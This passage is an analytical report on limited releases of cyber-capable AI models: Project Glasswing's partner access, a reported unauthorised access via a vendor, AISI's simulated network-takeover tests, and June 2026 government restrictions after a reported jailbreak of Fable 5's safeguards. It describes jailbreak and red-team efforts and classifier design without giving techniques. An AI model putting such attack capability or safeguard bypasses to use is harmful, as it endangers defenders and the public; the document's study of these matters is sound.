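Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement on 7 April. Anthropic first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's internal systems. Anthropic had never run such a check before an internal launch. Many of the partners had also been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

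### Who got the model and on what terms

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: AWS, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All are headquartered in the United States. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 unnamed organisations because they build or maintain critical software.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a clearer criterion for this group: a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many came from industries with few members in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications.

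This is a sensible way to fill a small number of places, but outsiders could not check how Anthropic applied it because the company published neither a full list of partners nor the estimates behind its choices. It said the expansion followed weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, but did not say how much each influenced the choice.

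Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, an average of about $2 million for each of the first 50 organisations. Once the credits ended, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. They could use the model through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), Bedrock access was limited to the Northern Virginia region and to organisations on an allow-list, and AWS would contact those organisations itself.

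The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity work. Partners that joined in June also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but Anthropic did not publish them. We therefore don't know, for example, whether a partner had to limit how many staff could use the model or bar contractors from using it.

Anthropic used different safeguards for different dangers. It applied filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, as it did with its other advanced models. For cybersecurity, it used classifiers that sorted requests into three groups:

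- prohibited uses, which are rarely innocent, such as writing a computer worm
- high-risk uses that are sometimes legitimate, such as turning a flaw into a working attack
- uses that are often legitimate, such as looking for flaws

Anthropic monitored all three groups but blocked none of them, because security teams need to do much of this work. It planned to block the first group and most of the second in a model for the general public. The partners therefore had a less restricted model than Anthropic was willing to sell to everyone, and the company relied on its choice of partners to prevent misuse.

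### The reported unauthorised access

Anthropic's choice to limit the model to selected partners came into question two weeks after the launch. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online chat group had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises the report. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model. According to Bloomberg, the group had not used it for cyberattacks and still had access when the report appeared.

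As evidence, the group showed screenshots and gave a live demonstration to Bloomberg, The Next Web reported. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that the access extended beyond them. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* carries the same confirmation from AFP. Anthropic does not appear to have published its findings.

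If the report is right, the group used the model for two weeks before the public learned of it. Anthropic's classifiers might not have flagged the group, because they screened for dangerous requests and the group reportedly made none. To catch users like these, Anthropic would have had to check who was using each account.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also claimed that China must have breached the model. His argument about the leak is persuasive and applies even more strongly after the June expansion, but his claim about China is a guess. The group relied partly on a member with a job at a contractor, and its success does not show that anyone else found a way in. The reports also describe people using the model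 on someone else's servers, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

### Which claims outsiders could check

Anthropic made several kinds of claim about the model, and outsiders could check some far better than others.

| Claim | Who produced it | Who else could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 on the CyberGym benchmark, against 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Organisations with access to the model |
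| More than 10,000 serious flaws in partners' software | The partners, with Anthropic adding up the total | Each partner, for its own share |
| 1,587 of 1,752 reviewed open-source findings valid | Six security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases | Maintainers who received the reports |
| Flaws patched and publicly recorded | The maintainers | Anyone |

CyberGym measures how often a model can reproduce known flaws in real software from a short description. Anthropic ran the model once on each of the 1,507 tasks. With so many tasks, chance cannot explain its 16-point lead over Opus 4.6, but readers still had to trust that Anthropic ran the test fairly. R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026) notes that nobody had independently verified any of the scores it compares. A partner could in principle have repeated CyberGym, but probably not the mathematics or general coding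 tests, because partners were allowed to use the model only for cybersecurity.

The figure of 10,000 comes from a progress report that Anthropic published on 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). It counts flaws rated high or critical, the top two grades of severity. That averages 200 for each of the 50 partners, which is plausible given that Cloudflare alone reported 400. However, Anthropic did not explain who rated the partners' flaws, and a different rater could have produced a considerably different total.

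Its results for open-source software show why. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its findings there as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these by 22 May. They rejected 165 as false alarms and found that another 493 were real but less serious, leaving 1,094, or 62 per cent. If the partners' 10,000 were also the model's own ratings, the same rate would leave about 6,200 of them. If the partners' engineers had already corrected the ratings, the 10,000 would stand.

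Mozilla's result is easier to examine because Firefox is open source, so anyone can look at the repairs. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 for Firefox 148. The comparison between the models is less certain, because the number found also depends on how much code Mozilla searched and how much computing it used each time.

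Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) found the fix in OpenBSD's public list of corrections, dated 25 March, and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. Willison could not tell from the code how much help the model had needed to find the flaw.

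When maintainers have not yet fixed a flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash of its finding. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different string. Suppose Northfield writes a description of a flaw in May, publishes the hash and releases the description in August. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that Northfield has not altered the description. Until August, outsiders can't tell whether it describes a serious flaw, a trivial one or a mistake. Anthropic's (2026) list of hashes had 7,349 entries by 2 November 2026. Its dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared in public, so a careful reader would rely only on dates when outsiders saw the hash.

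Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, examined the list in June. His *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports only 27 repaired flaws with public details, although Anthropic had said that 88 had a public record. Anthropic had added nothing in almost three weeks, ten findings were past its own 90-day deadline for publication, and the list did not explain how severity was calculated. It also lacked the one flaw that Anthropic had identified by number in its original research. By November the list included that flaw and dozens of others, so the gaps Garrity found were at least partly due to delays.

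### The simulated network attack

The best outside evidence about the model's abilities came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

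In AISI's test, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. At Anthropic's prices for partners, an attempt that used 90 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens would cost $3,500.

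Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Let *p* be the chance that the model finishes on any one attempt, and suppose that the attempts are independent. The usual exact method finds a 95 per cent interval for *p* from two conditions:

The lower limit is about 7 per cent, the *p* at which 3 or more successes in 10 would happen 2.5 per cent of the time. The upper limit is about 65 per cent, the *p* at which 3 or fewer successes in 10 would happen 2.5 per cent of the time.

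The result is therefore compatible with a success rate anywhere from one in fifteen to almost two in three, which is too wide a range to report that Mythos Preview "succeeds 30 per cent of the time". A single success was enough to show that the model could complete the simulation, and the interval rules out a success rate very close to zero. Even a low rate would matter if an attacker could keep trying. At 7 per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about half.

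Real attackers may not get ten attempts, because a failed one can alert the people defending the network. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, poorly defended networks on its own, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. More attempts on the same simulation would narrow the statistical interval but wouldn't resolve this uncertainty.

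The model also failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents the control systems of an industrial site. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI did not treat the failure as proof that it is bad at attacking industrial control systems.

### Whether partners gained a useful head start

A head start helps if defenders get the model well before attackers get one as good and use the time to fix a substantial share of the flaws.

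On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without adequate safeguards. AISI had already tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones", which the model completed in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported this result in May, within about six weeks of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview.

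Anthropic's forecast could still be correct, since it was about "many" companies and OpenAI is only one. But attackers need only one suitable model, so defenders have less time than it takes many companies to catch up if the first to do so lets the public use its model without strong safeguards. AISI did not report whether the safeguards on GPT-5.5 would have stopped an ordinary customer from doing the same thing, so its test doesn't show that attackers had caught up in May.

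The matching scores of 3 out of 10 are also weak evidence that GPT-5.5 had caught up, because each has a wide interval. A model with a true success rate of 15 per cent would score exactly 3 about 13 per cent of the time, and a model with a rate of 50 per cent would do so about 12 per cent of the time. A standard interval for the difference between the two models' rates extends about 36 percentage points in either direction, so either model could be considerably better.

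AISI had meanwhile tested a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Test | Mythos Preview, April version | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| "Cooling Tower" | Not completed | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

The gap between six out of ten and three out of ten is weak evidence of a real difference, because two equally good models would differ by at least this much more than a third of the time by chance alone. The second simulation also favors Mythos Preview, since no other model had finished it. The two models were nearly level on AISI's shorter tasks, which were too easy to show which was stronger. Mythos Preview solved the six longest of these on every attempt, while GPT-5.5 did so on five and needed a larger token budget for the other.

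Glasswing's partners mainly used the model to look for unknown flaws in software that experts had already examined for years, and AISI's results don't directly measure that ability. A model could be good at working through a weakly defended network and only average at finding such flaws. The results suggest that by May one competitor was close to Anthropic in carrying out long simulated attacks. They don't show that the two models were equal across cybersecurity, but a company planning its defences would have been unwise to count on a six-month lead.

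The other half of the argument depends on repairs. The May figures below come from Anthropic's progress report and its public dashboard, as quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). They cover the open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself, not the partners' own code.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
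| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day between these dates, while its models found about 90 possible ones a day. The number found but not yet reported rose from roughly 21,000 to 33,000. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, 967 of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

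These numbers make the situation look somewhat worse than it was. Of the 1,596 reports sent by May, 1,129 had not been checked by anyone, because some maintainers had asked Anthropic for unchecked reports. Some of the unpatched "flaws" were therefore probably false alarms. Maintainers also repair some flaws without announcing it, and the November totals include findings by other Claude models. But Anthropic agreed that people could not verify and repair flaws as fast as its models found them. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked it to slow down.

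The partners did better with their own code. Within two weeks of the announcement, Mozilla had repaired all 271 flaws it counted, and Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. They could do this because they employed engineers who knew the software. Anthropic saw the same difference with Claude Opus 4.7, a model it sold to the public. Businesses used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks.

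On this evidence, the head start helped organisations that could repair their own software quickly. It did much less for volunteer projects, which needed more people as well as more time. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and offered up to $100 million in credits for running the model. The credits could pay for writing patches as well as finding flaws, but someone still had to review and release each patch.

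The harm the delay prevented is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone in April. The restriction period was also shorter than the launch post implied. In June, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, to the general public, a week after saying that no developer had yet built good enough safeguards.

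### Objections to a partner-only release

One objection is that Anthropic gave an advantage to companies that were already powerful. Anthropic replies that these companies' software runs nearly everywhere, so a hospital that has never heard of Glasswing is safer when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw. This is right about shared software but does not cover benefits that stay inside one company. For example, Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, while the bank's competitors had no access to the same help. Security companies such as CrowdStrike could also learn what the new models can do before smaller rivals do. Anthropic asked partners to share what they learned "to the extent they’re able", which leaves them considerable discretion.

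A second complaint is that a dangerous model nobody can test makes excellent publicity. OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Altman ran a competitor, but critics without that interest had said much the same about OpenAI and GPT-2 in 2019. Willison accepted that the claim was good for generating interest but thought the caution was justified, because maintainers he trusted were already reporting a rush of real flaws found with AI. Later evidence supports him on the main point. AISI's test and the public patches show that the model was unusually capable, though they do not confirm every number in the launch post.

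Maintainers of smaller projects received reports from Anthropic whether or not they could use the model. They could apply for access through another programme, Claude for Open Source, but Anthropic did not promise to accept them. According to Willison, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was already spending hours a day on security reports written with AI before the launch. A maintainer in this position might want the model to help sort the reports, or might prefer to receive fewer of them.

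The release also left out whole countries. Fixes to shared software protect everyone who uses it, but one country's health service or tax office may run on code that nobody else uses, and no foreign partner will scan it. Anthropic replied that it intended to expand much further abroad. It had also written that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, so it presumably meant to leave some countries out permanently. That may be a defensible security policy, but a private company was deciding which governments' software would be examined first.

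Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. About 200 had them at the time. On 6 October, Anthropic opened a larger programme with three levels of access. Security teams could apply, and Anthropic said it would move Glasswing's members into one of those levels. By November it was offering vetted organisations a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, for $8 and $40 per million tokens, less than a third of the original price.

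### Whether the preview was a release in law

In the system card, Anthropic wrote both that "the model has not been released" and that it had decided "to release the model to a small number of partners". The difference can matter legally, because some of a developer's duties under California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act depend on whether it has made a model available to others.

Under SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition has no minimum number of users and does not require general availability. It excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

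Anthropic could argue that the exclusion applies, since it called Glasswing a research preview and planned to publish what it learned. The argument is weak for most partners, because they were using the model to repair their own software and Anthropic had set a price for use after their credits ran out. Giving the model to AISI for testing fits the exclusion much better, but the preview as a whole was probably a deployment under SB 53.

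A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when deploying it. Anthropic published its system card on 7 April, the day it announced the preview, which would meet this requirement if deployment began that day. But many partners had already used the model for several weeks. The exclusion would probably cover them if they were helping to evaluate an unfinished version. If they were already doing the same work as after the launch, Anthropic may have deployed the model before publishing the system card. Anthropic has not described those weeks in enough detail to show which was the case.

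Under EU law, by contrast, a company places a general-purpose model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The supply can be paid or free, so free credits make no difference, and the company doesn't have to offer the model to everyone. A model supplied to only one French power company under an ordinary commercial contract would probably count.

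It is unclear whether Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview in the EU, and if so when. In April its named partners were American and Bedrock offered the model only from Virginia, but an American company could have engineers in Dublin who used the Virginia server. The partners added in June came from more than 15 countries. Anthropic did not list the countries, but at least one of the new partners was probably in the EU. The system card names Anthropic Ireland as the provider of the company's general-purpose models in the European Economic Area, which shows that Anthropic had European rules in mind but not that any European customer had this model.

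If the model was on the EU market, Anthropic had to give regulators technical documentation on request and publish a summary of its training data. For a model this capable, it would also have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the preview under either law. A developer that wanted to avoid the question could publish the report without putting the model on general sale, as Anthropic did with its system card.

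## Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, 2026: the US government and the first users

Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview, though it worked with the US government and others before expanding the group. On 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic announced that expansion, President Donald Trump signed an executive order giving the government a formal role in such choices. By the end of the month, federal officials had forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer models and were approving the first customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

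### The order of 2 June

The White House published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It introduced the term "covered frontier model" for an AI model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold. Trump gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests and set the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects the government's most sensitive computer systems, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

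The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model in development was a covered frontier model. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and could choose those partners with the government. Trump also told the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

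Suppose Northfield plans to give Larch to forty security firms on 1 October. Under the order, it could let the government test Larch from 1 September and settle the list of firms with officials during that month. The public would get Larch later, on a date the order doesn't specify. The 30 days in the order come before the release to partners, although Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* describes them as coming before public release. A developer that followed every step could therefore take much longer than 30 days to reach ordinary customers.

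BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that a draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. Before that draft, some officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines before they can be sold. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* notes that both the draft and the final text ruled out requiring such approval. Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing a model.

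This bar only stops officials from using that section as a source of licensing powers. They keep any powers they have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a note for the law firm Skadden, that developers who stayed out would face no penalty but might find it harder to win government contracts or to be chosen as trusted partners themselves.

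### One model under two names

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive security work. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

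The classifiers that diverted dangerous requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 also caught many harmless ones. Anthropic did this deliberately and explained why in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published three weeks after the launch. If a classifier blocks only clearly dangerous requests, any mistake lets something dangerous through. If it also blocks a wide band of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic calls a safety margin, a user who gets slightly past it usually reaches only harmless material. The drawback is that it also blocks ordinary requests from programmers. Anthropic told Fortune that at least 95 per cent of early sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, and conceded that some harmless requests would be blocked at first.

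Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat these safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that people would probably find narrower jailbreaks.

### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

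Officials gave several reasons, which do not fit together well. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters (2026), which saw a copy. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, instead cited a fault in Fable 5's safeguards. According to his account, as summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that it could bypass them. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. An unnamed official, quoted by Axios and then in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, said the model had to stay locked down until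 the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

Each reason would justify a different measure. Fear of Russian or Chinese military intelligence would justify barring those users, but the order also barred Canadian accountants and the foreign engineers who maintained the model. A fault in Fable 5's safeguards doesn't explain the ban on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and relied on Anthropic's choice of partners. The wish to protect government systems first would explain both bans, but it would also justify keeping the models from Americans, since an attacker can be American. Export controls are meant only to keep technology from foreigners. Transformer argued that officials wanted a complete withdrawal and knew that a ban on foreigners would produce one. The unnamed official's remark makes this plausible, though it doesn't prove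 that Lutnick had the same aim.

Anthropic answered the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, and that the demonstration it had reviewed showed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic did not think a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new frontier models.

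Anthropic's later account was more detailed and slightly less favourable. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, which may be what Sacks meant by a "cyber weapon". Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

If that test was fair, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep this ability from anyone, because an attacker could have used one of the other eight models. The test can't rule out that the same technique would have worked on harder tasks that only Fable 5 could do. Anthropic said the technique exposed no such ability, but it had an interest in saying so, and outsiders could not check while the model was switched off.

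On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick twelve questions about this in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the ability that worried him was unique to these models, whether his department had tested all models against the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked who would decide when the public could use the models again.

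At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, as the source of that evaluation. Anthropic, however, says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If both accounts are right, the safeguards were probably not the testers' main worry. The testers may also have reached that conclusion about the safeguards only after the order.

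### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department controls exports of goods, software and technology that could harm national security. It normally does this by adding items to a published list, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which requires the company to get a licence for a particular export from then on. Commerce does not have to consult the public first, and Kessler said other departments did not have to approve the letter to Anthropic. Commerce had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, believes the Anthropic letter was the first time the government had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

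Customers of Fable 5 sent it messages and received answers, while the weights stayed on servers that Anthropic or its hosts controlled. The government would have had a simpler case if Anthropic had been sending the weights abroad, because a copy of the weights is the technology itself. An export control on the weights alone would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

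Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether a message and its answer can count as an export. Under the department's rules, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works. The department also treats cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Similarly, a customer who chats with Fable 5 learns nothing about its weights or design.

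The government could reply that a determined customer can learn a great deal about a model by distillation, which means training an imitation on many thousands of its answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign companies of doing this. But the export rules already cover a similar case. Software companies usually distribute object code, the form a computer runs, and keep the readable source code private. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from the object code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should matter for a model if it doesn't for an ordinary program.

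Rozenshtein suggested another legal basis for the controls. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include software for cyberattacks. A model's answer might therefore be a controlled export if it explains how to build such software. That could justify blocking certain answers, but it is a weak basis for banning every foreigner from making harmless requests, such as asking for a recipe, unless the government can show that Anthropic's filters don't work. The letter controlled the models themselves and did not identify any such answers.

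Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in a limited set of countries, although his order covered the whole world. The order seems to have had a weak legal basis. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether the order was legal.

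### How the models came back

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to a small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Permitted for organisations on a government list |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back worldwide on Anthropic's own services | Back for a set of US organisations |

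Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return first, even though it had fewer safeguards. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he attached a list of approved organisations to a letter of 26 June and allowed those organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use the model. He could change the list at any time. This order suggests that officials trusted a short list of known users more than classifiers on a model open to the public.

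To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, so the public got a somewhat more restrictive product than the one Anthropic had launched. After the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. The word "approve" is odd because an order issued four weeks earlier had authorised no licensing.

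Beyond this jailbreak, Anthropic also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, lend staff and computing power for testing, and give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security. Not all of this was new, since Anthropic had already been testing models with the government for nearly two years.

The government kept its influence over Mythos 5 after the export controls ended. On 30 June Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials to extend the model to its other American and foreign partners. By then no published rule required Anthropic to ask the government, but it had good reason to, having just lost its two best models for more than two weeks.

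Anthropic used the episode to propose a common way of rating jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each one on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Anthropic's evidence about the Amazon report mainly concerns the first two. Other models could do the same things, which suggests a low score on the first, and Anthropic called the technique narrow, which suggests a low score on the second. A shared scale would have required Anthropic and Sacks to say which point they disagreed about, but it would not have removed the disagreement, since Sacks would presumably have given different scores.

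### GPT-5.6 and the twenty customers

The government restricted OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 before Fable 5 was available again. OpenAI had three new models ready, the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month and thought it might have to release the models in stages. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 customers.

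Quartz (2026) reported that the request came from two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. A source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026) that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results partly support this. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of cyberattack skills, while producing about a third as much output. Sol found bugs and some components of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but did not assemble a complete attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol fell below the "Critical" threshold in its safety policy, so the policy did not require OpenAI to withhold the model from the public. Anthropic's policy had likewise not required it to restrict Mythos Preview.

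On 26 June OpenAI opened all three models to about 20 organisations, through its API and its coding tool Codex. Quartz reported that access was also available through Amazon Bedrock. The restriction applied even to Terra, which OpenAI described as roughly equal to GPT-5.5, a model the public already had.

OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the choice of customers differently. In its public post, OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The Information reported that Altman had told staff in a memo the day before that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered names and the government gave feedback. These accounts are compatible if OpenAI proposed the customers and the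 government could reject them. Altman's wording is more informative because OpenAI could have shared a list of customers without giving the government a veto.

OpenAI accepted the preview as the quickest way to a general release. But it objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default" because, in its view, the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. It hoped to agree with the government on a repeatable process for later models.

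OpenAI also wanted to learn from the preview whether its filters interrupted legitimate work. The twenty vetted organisations could give it some evidence, but they were unlikely to behave like attackers or like the millions of people who would use the model in July. OpenAI had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on a single A100 chip to run automated searches for jailbreaks, and human testers continued the work after 26 June.

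CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI widened the preview worldwide shortly before opening the models to the public on 9 July. Altman called the government's technical abilities "impressive" and said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with officials, Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported. It is unclear from his remark whether the changes were to the model, its safeguards or only the release plan.

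### How the two restrictions compare

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | A binding licence requirement under export law | A request |
| Timing | Three days after launch | Before public launch |
| Evidence made public | Reasons in a letter, and Anthropic's account of the jailbreak | OpenAI's test results, and an unnamed source's comparison with Mythos |
| Who lost access | Every user, including those already relying on the models | Nobody, but most customers had to wait |
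| What ended it | A new classifier, government tests and promises by Anthropic | Government tests and unspecified changes by OpenAI |
| Time until public access | 19 days | 13 days |

The difference in legal force is smaller than it appears in the table. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but it received the request while Fable 5 was still off the market. Kessler later told the House that companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the process in the June order. OpenAI might well have agreed without that pressure, since it had been briefing the government for weeks. But it had just seen a competitor lose its best product, so it couldn't treat the request as purely voluntary.

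A delay before launch does less damage than a recall. Customers waiting for GPT-5.6 could keep using GPT-5.5, and none of them had yet built anything on the new model. Fable 5's customers already had access, and some had presumably begun moving their work to it when it was withdrawn on a Friday evening. Security teams using Mythos 5 lost access too, though they may have been able to return to Mythos Preview, which the directive did not cover. CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, concluded that the order, intended to stop attackers, had hurt defenders and angered Europeans.

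In both cases, the government published no standard for the developer to meet. Anthropic knows that a 99 per cent block rate and a set of promises were enough in June, and OpenAI knows which changes satisfied officials in July. Northfield, arriving with Larch in September, would not know whether a 95 per cent block rate would be enough, or whether the promises had mattered more than the classifier.

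### The August framework

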